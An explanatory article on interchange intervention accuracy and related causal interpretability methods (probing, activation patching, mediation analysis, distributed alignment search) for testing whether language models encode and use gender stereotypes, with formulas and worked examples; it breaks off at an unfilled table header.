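# Interchange intervention accuracy as a measure of stereotype encoding in language models

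## Stereotypes in language models and the difference between encoding and use

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score for testing a hypothesis about how a neural network produces its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. IIA is the share of cases in which it does. Some researchers now use it to test whether a language model encodes a social stereotype, such as a link between technicians and men, in a form that affects its answers.

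In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) use short texts like the following. The first sentence is about a technician who is having a bad day, and it uses the pronoun "they" for the technician. The second is about a well-rested customer and uses "he". In the third, the technician reports that the repair is done, and a blank replaces the technician's pronoun. A model that fills the blank with "he" is wrong, because the first sentence established the technician's pronoun as "they".

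A stereotype is the most obvious explanation for the answer "he". Here, a stereotype is an association between a social group or role and an attribute that a model applies without evidence about the individual, and in this case the model would be applying it against the evidence. But "he" is also the last pronoun before the blank, so a model that repeats the most recent pronoun would give the same answer, as would one that favors "he" for every occupation. Trinley and colleagues report that on an earlier test of this task, models did best with "he", worse with "she" and worst with singular "they", even when the text mentioned nobody but the technician.

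A better-chosen text removes some of the ambiguity. If the customer's pronoun is "she", a model that repeats the last pronoun writes "she", so an answer of "he" is evidence against repetition. A general lean toward "he" could still explain that answer, and a tester can check for it by replacing the technician with a nurse. Such tests are useful, but each new text rules out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. A model may also run several of these processes at once, in which case the output shows only which one determined the answer.

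### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers, and the more recent Llama-3.2-3B has 28. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and a feedforward network works on each position separately. The layer adds its results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

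An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position. For example, the experiments in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) look for a person's birth year in Llama-2-7B's residual stream at layer 8, over the last token of the person's name. This activation consists of 4,096 numbers, each of which is a neuron. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a concept such as gender may correspond to a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, rather than to a single neuron.

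Somewhere between the word "technician" and the blank, the model's activations may contain a component that represents "male", and later layers may use that component to predict "he". These two claims need separate evidence.

### Behavioural measures and probes

Researchers study stereotypes in language models with behavioural measures, probes and interventions. Behavioural measures give the weakest evidence about what inside a model produces its answer, probes give stronger evidence, and interventions give the strongest.

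A behavioural bias measure uses outputs alone. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares the probabilities of two possible next words after "The nurse said that". In its worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14, where 1 would mean the two were equally likely. Other measures compare decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had models screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, and found gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and of women over men.

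A measure like this is the right one for deciding whether a hiring tool treats applicants equally, but it is a poor guide to what the model encodes. The same models had shown very little bias on a simpler prompt, and the gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. A gap of zero on one prompt therefore does not establish that the association is absent. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either, because it gave neutral-sounding justifications for the skewed decisions.

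A probe is a classifier trained to read an attribute from a model's activations without changing how the model runs. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) describes probes that predict, mostly with high accuracy, whether a model is about to pick a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one or "unknown". Such results are easy to obtain and to overinterpret, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use.

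A probe's score depends heavily on the test texts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes a probe that separates "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" perfectly. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On realistic text, where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same probe on the same model scores 0.70. Most of the drop comes from these unmarked sentences. If 30% of sentences carry a marker, both members of a pair lack one 49% of the time, and the probe ranks those pairs at chance. Even if it ranks nearly all the other pairs correctly, it cannot score above about 0.75.

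The probe may also do some of the learning itself. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019, in which every word is assigned a random label and the probe is trained to predict those labels. In one later comparison, a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real grammatical task and 91.9% on the random one. Because the labels were random, the second score probably reflects what the probe learned, not information the model had encoded for some purpose.

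### Why a readable attribute may have no effect

A model can encode gender without using it. In a toy example, the activation has only two numbers, *g* for the gender that a name suggests and *q* for the applicant's qualifications, and the rest of the model computes its score as 0·*g* + 3·*q*. A probe can read *g* perfectly, but changing *g* does not change the score. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the later layers need not respond to all of them.

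A model can encode information it has no use for. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the resulting representations with up to about 82% accuracy, as well as they did from models trained on both tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors used to start training. In a related comparison that started from random vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

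In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly measured the use of encoded information in BERT, an early transformer that predicts the word at each position of a sentence. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could beat a constant guess. Then they let BERT finish its prediction. As a control, they deleted the same number of directions at random. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

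| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after deleting the property | Words correct after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified the start of a phrase far more often than the 59% expected from guessing, yet deleting that information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no meaningful correlation with importance for the prediction. Elazar and colleagues note that they deleted the information just before the word-prediction step, so an earlier layer may already have used phrase boundaries. Such an experiment can therefore show only that the information is unused from that point onward.

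Van Koevering and Field (2026) report the nearest parallel for gender in *It's How You Ask*. They took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added an instruction to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name. The name's gender had virtually no effect on the responses, but a probe recovered it from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the comparison of responses appears to have used GPT-4, so the two results illustrate the gap between encoding and use but do not demonstrate it within one model.

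Perhaps more often, the gender associations a model encodes predict its behaviour, but imperfectly. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, located a gender direction in each of four open models and measured where 470 first names fell along it. They then put the same names into biographies and asked the models for the person's occupation. Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians more reliably when they had feminine names and pastors more reliably when they had masculine ones. Across 28 occupations, the bias inferred from the gender direction correlated with the bias in the answers at 0.61 in that model and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. But the internal measure missed the bias for nurses and journalists, and falsely indicated bias for physicians and accountants.

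A probe can also combine information that a model uses with information that it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the activations down into thousands of features. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most heavily were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, while deleting features that had high weights only in the probe flipped 6%. The study examined truth rather than gender, but the argument does not depend on which attribute is probed.

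### Interventions and the tracing of gender bias

The deletion experiments distinguished information the model uses from information it only encodes by changing activations and observing the output. Deletion is a crude way to intervene, since it may leave a vector unlike anything the model normally computes. Activation patching instead overwrites some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

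A third option is to move an activation along one chosen direction. Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender from the difference between the groups' average activations, then shifted activations along them to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps in interview rates shrank, typically to under 1% and always below 2.5%. This is much better evidence of use than any probe score, because changing the encoded attribute changed the decisions.

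According to the history by Mueller and colleagues, probing spread with the first large pretrained language models, around 2018 and 2019, when only a few researchers were manipulating activations. Vig and colleagues popularised the causal approach in 2020 with a study of gender bias. They borrowed causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which acts on the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator, and in a language model the mediator is a neuron or an attention head.

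The procedure starts from the nurse sentence with its ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" in the text raises "he" to 31.5% and lowers "she" to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find the indirect effect of a single neuron, the researchers leave "nurse" in the text and set only that neuron to the value it had in the "man" run:

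indirect effect = (ratio for "nurse" with the neuron's value from "man") / (ratio for "nurse") − 1

The direct effect is the effect of changing the text while holding the neuron at its old value. On the sentences about professions, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small but 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

Much of the bias passed through a few components. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had the same effect as intervening on all 144. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. This comparison slightly overstates how concentrated the bias is, because many of the remaining heads had the opposite effect. Among neurons, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises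 the result as bias passing through about 4% of neurons.

These numbers show where the model carries gender information to the pronoun. They are weaker evidence about stereotypes, because the replacement word was "man", which goes with "he" by meaning and not because of any assumption about who does which job. A neuron with a large indirect effect helps to carry gender from a noun to a pronoun. It likely also carries the association between nurses and women, but that is a further inference.

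### What IIA adds

An indirect effect measures how far the output moved, while IIA measures how often the output moved to the answer that a stated hypothesis predicts. The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a causal model, a small diagram of named variables. In the technician example, the occupation might determine a stereotyped pronoun, which then determines the answer. The researcher next runs the model on a sentence about a nurse, takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the stereotyped pronoun, and copies it into the run on the sentence about the technician. The hypothesis now predicts "she". If the model writes "she", the swap counts as a success. If it writes "they", the swap had an effect, possibly a large one, but counts as a failure. The swap also fails if the probability of "he" drops from 90% to 55%, because "he" is still the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023)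 defines the score as the proportion of such swaps on which the network behaves as the hypothesis predicts.

An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab uses an example to show why this requires more than correct behaviour. A network adds three numbers without error, and the hypothesis is that it starts by adding the first two. The researcher runs it on 1, 3, 5 and replaces the supposed intermediate sum with the one from 4, 5, 6, which is 9. If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. Any other output means that the network does not compute the sum in this way, or at least not in the place where the researcher looked, however reliably it adds. In the same framework, mediation analysis is the simple case of a chain with one variable between input and output.

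IIA counts a match the same whether the model favors the predicted word by a small or a large margin, so it discards the information about size that an indirect effect retains. It can also leave the technician's "he" ambiguous. If repeating the last pronoun and following a stereotype would produce the same word after the swap, a match supports both explanations equally, and the researcher has to find pairs of texts on which their predictions differ.

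## How interchange intervention accuracy is defined and calculated

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method behind the score. A researcher writes a causal model, searches for the part of the network that corresponds to each variable, and then tests the model with swaps. The search usually involves training and raises problems of its own. The explanation here assumes that the search has already produced a candidate, consisting of one layer, one token position, and some part of the activation there.

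### The causal model

*Causal Abstraction* defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a function for each variable that determines its value from the values of the others. The researcher sets the input variables directly.

Trinley and colleagues express the stereotype hypothesis with three variables. *O* is the occupation in the text and has 60 possible values, such as "technician" and "nurse". *S* is the stereotypical pronoun for that occupation, and *Y* is the pronoun that fills the blank. Both *S* and *Y* can be "he", "she" or "they". A lookup table maps each occupation to its value of *S*, and *Y* copies *S*. The hypothesis has no variable for context, so it predicts the stereotypical pronoun even where the text has already established a different one.

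Trinley and colleagues filled in the lookup table by giving each language model the final sentence without any context and recording its most likely pronoun. "Stereotype" here therefore means the model's default pronoun, not who does the job or what people believe about it. The default for "technician" is "he" in Llama-3.1-8B, "they" in Llama-3.1-70B and "she" in OLMo-2-7B, so the same pair of texts can have different correct answers for different models.

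### One swap, step by step

The researcher scores the model's output on the base input and takes the replacement activation from the source input. For example, the base could be "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair", and the source could be a similar sentence about a nurse. Llama-3.1-8B defaults to "he" for the technician and "she" for the nurse.

The researcher first makes the swap in the causal model, which needs no neural network. On the source, *S* is "she". The researcher then runs the causal model on the base with *S* held at "she", so *Y* is also "she". This value of *Y* is the counterfactual label, the output expected after the swap if the hypothesis is correct. In this causal model, the label is always the stereotypical pronoun of the source occupation, because *Y* depends only on *S*. Other causal models combine the two inputs, as in the addition example, where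 the label of 14 was a sum of 9 from the source plus a 5 from the base.

The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the language model by copying the chosen part of the activation from the source run into the base run. The other activations at that layer keep their values from the base run, and the remaining layers finish the computation.

The language model assigns a probability to every token, while the causal model returns a single pronoun, so comparing the result with the label requires a rule for reading the output. Trinley and colleagues take whichever of "he", "she" and "they" has the highest probability and ignore other tokens, because a word such as "the" sometimes has a higher probability than any pronoun. A swap can therefore count as a success even if the model would have produced some other word when generating text freely. *PLOT* (2026), which gives one of the more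 recent definitions of IIA, lets the researcher choose the rule, as long as the two outputs agree in a sense that suits the task.

### The formula

In symbols, the score is:

IIA = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ 1[ κ(*M*(*bᵢ*; *A* ← *A*(*sᵢ*))) = *C*(*bᵢ*; *S* ← *S*(*sᵢ*)) ]

The sum runs over *n* pairs, where *bᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the base and source of pair *i*. *M* is the language model, and *A* is the part of its activation under test. *A*(*sᵢ*) is the set of values of that part in the source run, and the arrow means that these values replace those from the base run. The function κ turns the language model's probabilities into a single answer. The expression to the right of the equals sign is the counterfactual label, where *C* is the causal model and *S*(*sᵢ*) is the stereotypical pronoun for the source. The indicator function 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

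*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the score with a sum over every ordered pair of possible inputs. Order matters because copying from the nurse sentence into the technician sentence is a different test from copying the other way. A pair may also use the same text as base and source, in which case the swap changes nothing. *Causal Abstraction* points out that a score computed only on such pairs is simply how accurately the causal model predicts the network's behaviour.

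### An example with eight pairs

The stereotypical pronouns in this table are those Trinley and colleagues recorded for Llama-3.1-8B, but the outputs after the swap are invented. The sentences contain no pronoun for the worker, the only possible answers are "he" and "she", and before any swap the model gives each base occupation its stereotypical pronoun.

| Pair | Base occupation | Source occupation | Counterfactual label | Output after the swap | Match |
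|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | technician (he) | mechanic (he) | he | he | 1 |
| 2 | plumber (he) | engineer (he) | he | he | 1 |
| 3 | nurse (she) | librarian (she) | she | she | 1 |
| 4 | receptionist (she) | hairdresser (she) | she | she | 1 |
| 5 | technician (he) | nurse (she) | she | she | 1 |
| 6 | secretary (she) | electrician (he) | he | he | 1 |
| 7 | carpenter (he) | teacher (she) | she | he | 0 |
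| 8 | paralegal (she) | surgeon (he) | he | she | 0 |

The matches add up to 6, so IIA is 6/8 = 0.75.

In pairs 1 to 4, the two occupations have the same stereotype, so the hypothesis predicts no change. The model would match the label on these pairs even if the swap did nothing, which is one reason to compare a score with a baseline. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call a pair "impactful" if the swap changes the causal model's output. Only pairs 5 to 8 are impactful, and the swap succeeds on half of them.

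The score therefore depends on what fraction of the pairs have matching stereotypes. If that fraction is *w* and the success rates stay the same, IIA is *w* + 0.5(1 − *w*). For the same language model and the same swap, IIA is 0.75 if half the pairs have matching stereotypes, 0.95 if nine in ten do, and 0.5 if none do.

### Labels from a second run of the language model

Writing an explicit causal model is harder when the output depends on many things besides the attribute of interest. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had language models answer "Yes" or "No" to invented university applications. Each profile contained a grade average, the numbers of clubs and strong recommendation letters, and a name that suggested the applicant's race. An explicit causal model would need an arbitrary rule for how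 many letters make up for a low grade average. Nguyen and Tan therefore used the language model itself as the causal model.

To get the label, the researcher builds a third profile with the base applicant's qualifications and the source applicant's name, and records the language model's answer. Suppose the base applicant is Connor, with an average of 3.1 and one letter, and the source applicant is Lakesha, with 3.8 and three letters. The third profile has Lakesha's name, an average of 3.1 and one letter. If the model answers "No" to this profile, the label is "No", whatever it answered to the other two. The researcher then runs the model on Connor's profile with part of the activation swapped in from Lakesha's. If the swap carries over her better grades along with the effect of her name, the model may answer "Yes", and the pair fails.

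The two kinds of label depend on different assumptions. An explicit causal model requires the lookup table to be right, but a table with one pronoun per occupation doesn't record how strong each default is. If the language model's pronoun probabilities favor "he" by 51% to 49% for one occupation and by 99% to 1% for another, both occupations get the same entry. The causal model also assumes that the stereotype alone determines the answer. When the output doesn't follow the source's stereotype, the result doesn't show whether the chosen part of the activation lacks the stereotype or whether later layers give more weight to something else, such as a pronoun in the text.

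Rerunning the language model avoids the lookup table but assumes that the edit to the input changes only the attribute of interest. A name can suggest gender, age or class as well as race. Nguyen and Tan took most of their names from a list with equal numbers of men's and women's names for each race, so race and gender don't vary together across the whole set. But changing Connor to Lakesha changes both race and gender, and the label reflects the combined effect. A high score is evidence that the swap reproduces the effect of changing the name, but attributing that effect to race requires a further argument.

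Labels from a second run can also make success trivial. If the source and base names have the same number of tokens, a researcher could swap the vectors that represent the name before the first layer. This is equivalent to typing the other name, so the output would match the label every time. The result is informative only when the swap happens later in the network or involves a small part of the activation. The same swap might not match an explicit stereotype label, because the model may not give the stereotypical answer even when given the source text itself. A high score against an explicit label is therefore better evidence for the particular hypothesis, if the pairs are well chosen.

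### What a score of 1 means

If IIA is 1 over every ordered pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Replacing the value of the causal model's variable with its value from another input always gives the same output as making the corresponding change in the network. According to Geiger, Wu and colleagues, the causal model then explains how the network behaves, and a person can reason about its few variables instead of the thousands of numbers in an activation. This conclusion applies only to the inputs in the set and the part of the activation tested. Nguyen and Tan also note that several causal models can fully explain the same decisions, so the explanation may not be unique.

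Geiger, Wu and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that answers every input correctly but scores below 1. It takes two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. It has two internal units:

*h₁* = 0.45*x₁* + 0.05*x₂*

*h₂* = 0.05*x₁* + 0.5*x₂*

The network outputs "true" if *h₁* + *h₂* is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is correct on all four possible inputs.

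The hypothesis is that *h₁* stores the first input and *h₂* stores the second. Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and *h₁* is copied from the source. The causal model takes "true" from the source and "true" from the base, so its label is "true". In the network, *h₁* is 0.45 and *h₂* is 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so the answer is "false". The network reaches the right answer on ordinary inputs only because of two small contributions of 0.05, both of which the swap removes.

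Testing two units on 16 ordered pairs takes 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to train networks to match a causal model, and they used one of the failed swaps as a training example. A single update to the weights raised the score to 100% and left the network's four ordinary answers unchanged.

### Why researchers sample pairs

The tiny network has only four inputs, but the number of ordered pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. Trinley and colleagues draw their pronoun texts from a collection of over 5 million entries, which would make over 25 trillion pairs, each requiring its own run of the language model. Researchers therefore estimate the score on a sample. Trinley and colleagues built sets of 14,400 examples and kept a fifth of each, or 2,880, for evaluation.

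If the pairs were independent random draws, the standard error of a score *p* would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 0.75, this is about 0.15 with eight pairs and 0.008 with 2,880. The real uncertainty is greater because the pairs share 60 occupations and a limited set of sentence templates. A sample also cannot show that the true score is perfect. Even if all 2,880 swaps succeeded and the pairs were independent, a true failure rate of about one in a thousand would remain plausible.

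Whatever the sample size, researchers must choose which pairs to include. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions researchers should evaluate. *Causal Abstraction* defines IIA as an average under a probability distribution over swaps, which the researcher has to supply. Nguyen and Tan, for example, balanced their pairs so that changes in the answer from "Yes" to "No" would not outnumber changes from "No" to "Yes".

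### Scores below 1

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the method to a 2020 study of how language models handle negation and relations between word meanings. Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed it in 2021, but they did not report the share of successful swaps. They trained BERT to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". One of their hypotheses was that BERT works out how the two object phrases relate and uses this relation in its final answer.

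They took 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly and ran all one million ordered swaps at each candidate location. They linked two examples if the swap succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. The group also had to contain at least one impactful pair, to ensure that the variable affected the answer. At the best location, in the fourth layer, the group contained 383 examples. For an older type of network that performed much worse on the task, no hypothesis held on more than 25 examples.

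Within such a group, every swap succeeds and the causal model is an exact abstraction. Geiger, Lu and colleagues preferred this measure because a simple count of successes lacked the same theoretical grounding. Its weakness is that researchers find the group only after seeing the results, so they have no rule for deciding whether a new input belongs to it.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues switched to the proportion later the same year, and *Causal Abstraction* credits them with proposing IIA. They interpret intermediate scores by degree, so a higher score gives a person more justification for reasoning about the causal model instead of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls a causal model with a score of α an "α-on-average approximate causal abstraction" of the network. For the stereotype hypothesis in the eight-pair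 example, α is 0.75. The name adds precision but restates the score, so it supports no new conclusion.

*Causal Abstraction*, whose final version appeared in 2025, treats IIA as one of a family of measures. A researcher defines each measure by choosing how to compare the states of the two models, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarise the comparisons in one number. IIA compares only the outputs, scores each comparison as 1 or 0, and takes the mean. The researcher may also set a cutoff, η, above which the causal model counts as an approximate abstraction, but the theory does not specify a value for it. Geiger and his co-authors argue that the right measure depends on its use, and that safety may require an explanation to be perfectly faithful on some inputs but not on others.

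An earlier definition of approximate abstraction, attributed to Beckers and colleagues (2019), uses the largest error instead of the average. If each swap is scored only as a match or a mismatch, a single failure gives the worst possible result, so the eight-pair example does as badly as a hypothesis that fails on every pair. A single failure affects the average less, but the average doesn't show where the failures are. In the example, both are among the four pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a change.

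## How the part of the activation to swap is found

The simplest choice is to swap the whole activation at one layer and token position, which requires no training. But this copies everything the activation holds. Near the blank in a sentence about a nurse, that may include the occupation, the tense and the grammatical role of the missing word. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, call this test crude because a residual stream probably carries more variables at once than it has dimensions.

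A high score from swapping the whole activation at the final position in the last layers is weak evidence about stereotypes. That activation largely determines the next word, so copying all of it from a sentence about a nurse makes the model give that sentence's answer. If the counterfactual label is "she", this counts as a match even if the activation contains only the finished answer.

Swapping a single neuron has a different problem, because an attribute such as gender may lie along a direction that involves many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates this with a variant of the two-unit network described earlier, in which the weights rotate the two inputs by 20° so that each neuron mixes them. Copying the first neuron's value from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true) should change the answer to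 "true", but it stays "false". Rotating the axes back by 20° gives each input its own axis, and every swap then succeeds, which shows that the hypothesis was correct and the first swap failed because it used a single neuron.

### Swapping a subspace

A researcher can instead swap the component of the activation that lies along chosen directions. Let *U* be a matrix whose columns are these directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. The matrix *P* = *UU*ᵀ keeps the component of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. If *h*(*b*) and *h*(*s*) are the base and source activations, the activation after the swap is:

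*h*′ = (*I* − *P*) *h*(*b*) + *P* *h*(*s*)

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first term is the base activation's component outside the subspace, and the second is the source activation's component inside it. Setting *P* = *I* swaps the whole activation, while projecting onto a single neuron's axis swaps only that neuron.

With one direction *u*, the formula becomes *h*′ = *h*(*b*) + (*u*·*h*(*s*) − *u*·*h*(*b*)) *u*. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this version to study grammar.

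For an invented example, suppose the activation has two numbers, *h₁* and *h₂*, and the later layers compute two quantities from them:

*g* = 0.6*h₁* + 0.8*h₂*

*r* = −0.8*h₁* + 0.6*h₂*

The pronoun is feminine if *g* is positive and masculine if *g* is negative. It is a subject ("he" or "she") if *r* is positive and an object ("him" or "her") if *r* is negative. The base is a sentence about a technician with the activation (−2, −1), which gives "he". The source is a sentence about a nurse with the activation (2.8, 0.4), where the blank is an object, which gives "her". If the swap changes only the gender, the base's pronoun should change from "he" to "she".

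The direction for gender is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The source's component along it is 2 and the base's is −2, so the swap adds 4*u* = (2.4, 3.2) to the base activation and produces (0.4, 2.2).

| Part swapped | Activation after the swap | *g* | *r* | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, −1) | −2 | 1 | he |
| Whole activation | (2.8, 0.4) | 2 | −2 | her |
| First neuron | (2.8, −1) | 0.88 | −2.84 | her |
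| Second neuron | (−2, 0.4) | −0.88 | 1.84 | he |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 | 1 | she |

### Distributed alignment search

In a real model, the researcher doesn't know the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments* introduced in 2023, finds it by training.

The researcher first chooses a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, *k*, and then builds pairs of inputs, using the causal model to give each pair a counterfactual label. Training adjusts only a rotation, *R*, which starts at random. For each pair, the procedure multiplies both activations by *R*, replaces the first *k* numbers of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and multiplies the result by the inverse of *R* to return to the original axes. The language model then completes its run. This is the subspace swap described above, with the first *k* rows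 of *R* as the directions.

*R* must be orthogonal, meaning its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Such a matrix rotates the space without stretching it, so rotating back after the swap leaves the base activation's component outside the subspace unchanged.

Training also needs a loss, a number that falls as the result improves. IIA is unsuitable because it changes only when an answer flips, and a small adjustment to *R* usually flips none. DAS typically uses cross-entropy, which for a single correct answer is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the counterfactual label after the swap. If the label is "she", the loss is 1.61 when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.2, 0.51 at 0.6 and 0.05 at 0.95. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts *R* to lower the average loss. The language model's weights stay fixed, so training changes only which part of the activation the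 swap replaces.

The researcher then fixes *R* and calculates IIA, preferably on pairs not used in training, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) does. This matters because *R* has 16.8 million entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers, and training could fit them to peculiarities of the training pairs.

The first DAS results did not meet this standard, because *Finding Alignments* reported IIA on the training pairs and took the best of three random starts. In one experiment, a small network received two pairs of objects and classified whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesis was that the network compares the objects in each pair separately and then combines the results. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for an exhaustive search over groups of neurons. The gap is large, but a search with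 more freedom can also fit its training data more closely.

### Learning the size of the subspace

In ordinary DAS, the researcher must choose the subspace's number of dimensions beforehand. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls this number the intervention size. A subspace that is too small may miss part of the variable, and one that is too large may include unrelated information. In the experiment with four objects, which used a layer of 16 neurons, IIA was 0.88 with an intervention size of 1, 0.97 with 2, and 1.00 with 8. Testing every size is impractical for large activations, since one with 1,024 numbers would need 1,024 separate searches.

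Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size trainable in a method they call Boundless DAS. After the rotation, each coordinate *i* has a weight *mᵢ* between 0 and 1, and its new value is a blend of the base and source values:

new value = (1 − *mᵢ*) · base value + *mᵢ* · source value

The weights form a soft mask. For a subspace that starts at the first coordinate, the mask is approximately

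*mᵢ* = σ((*c* − *i*)/β)

where *c* is a trainable boundary, β is a temperature that controls how sharp the boundary is, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). The full formula has a second factor for the lower boundary, so that several variables can occupy neighbouring blocks of coordinates.

Suppose the boundary is at 100. With β = 50, coordinate 90 has a weight of 0.55 and coordinate 110 has a weight of 0.45, so both blend the two inputs and the gradient indicates which way to move the boundary. With β = 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Wu and colleagues gradually lowered β, the temperature, from 50 to 0.1 during training (annealing). Before scoring, they rounded the weights to 0 or 1, which makes the intervention an ordinary subspace swap.

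Wu and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, which had to answer "Yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "No" otherwise. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the dimensions, and IIA remained stable as the subspace shrank. In other runs the subspace shrank to nothing, which they interpret as finding no significant causal role for the activation at that location.

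### Searching layers and token positions

Each rotation applies to one location, so researchers have to train a separate one for each location they test. Wu and colleagues tested seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token position from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They ran each experiment from three random starts and kept the best result.

The scores depended strongly on the layer and token chosen. Swapping the comparison with the bounds worked best around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the price. Scores fell over the next few tokens, then rose again in later layers at the final token, where the model apparently copies the result before answering. A low score at one location is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the variable.

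A similar search is still common in 2026. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains a separate one-dimensional DAS at each candidate layer and position, then uses the best location for further analysis. The IIA a paper reports is therefore usually the highest from a search, which tends to inflate it. *PLOT* limits this inflation by using one set of pairs for training, a second for choosing the location and settings, and a third for the final score.

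*PLOT* also makes the search faster. It measures how swaps at each location change the language model's output, then runs DAS only where those changes best match the causal model's predictions. On a multiple-choice task with the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, this took about 25 minutes and gave an average IIA of 0.875, compared with about 510 minutes and 0.896 for running DAS at every layer.

### How DAS compares with other methods

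*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for locating variables by testing them on the same tasks, models and input pairs. Besides DAS and whole-activation swaps, it tested masking, which learns which coordinates to swap but cannot create new directions. It applied masks to neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set.

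The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers and sets of input pairs, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Continent of a city | Position of the correct option | Letter of the correct option | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
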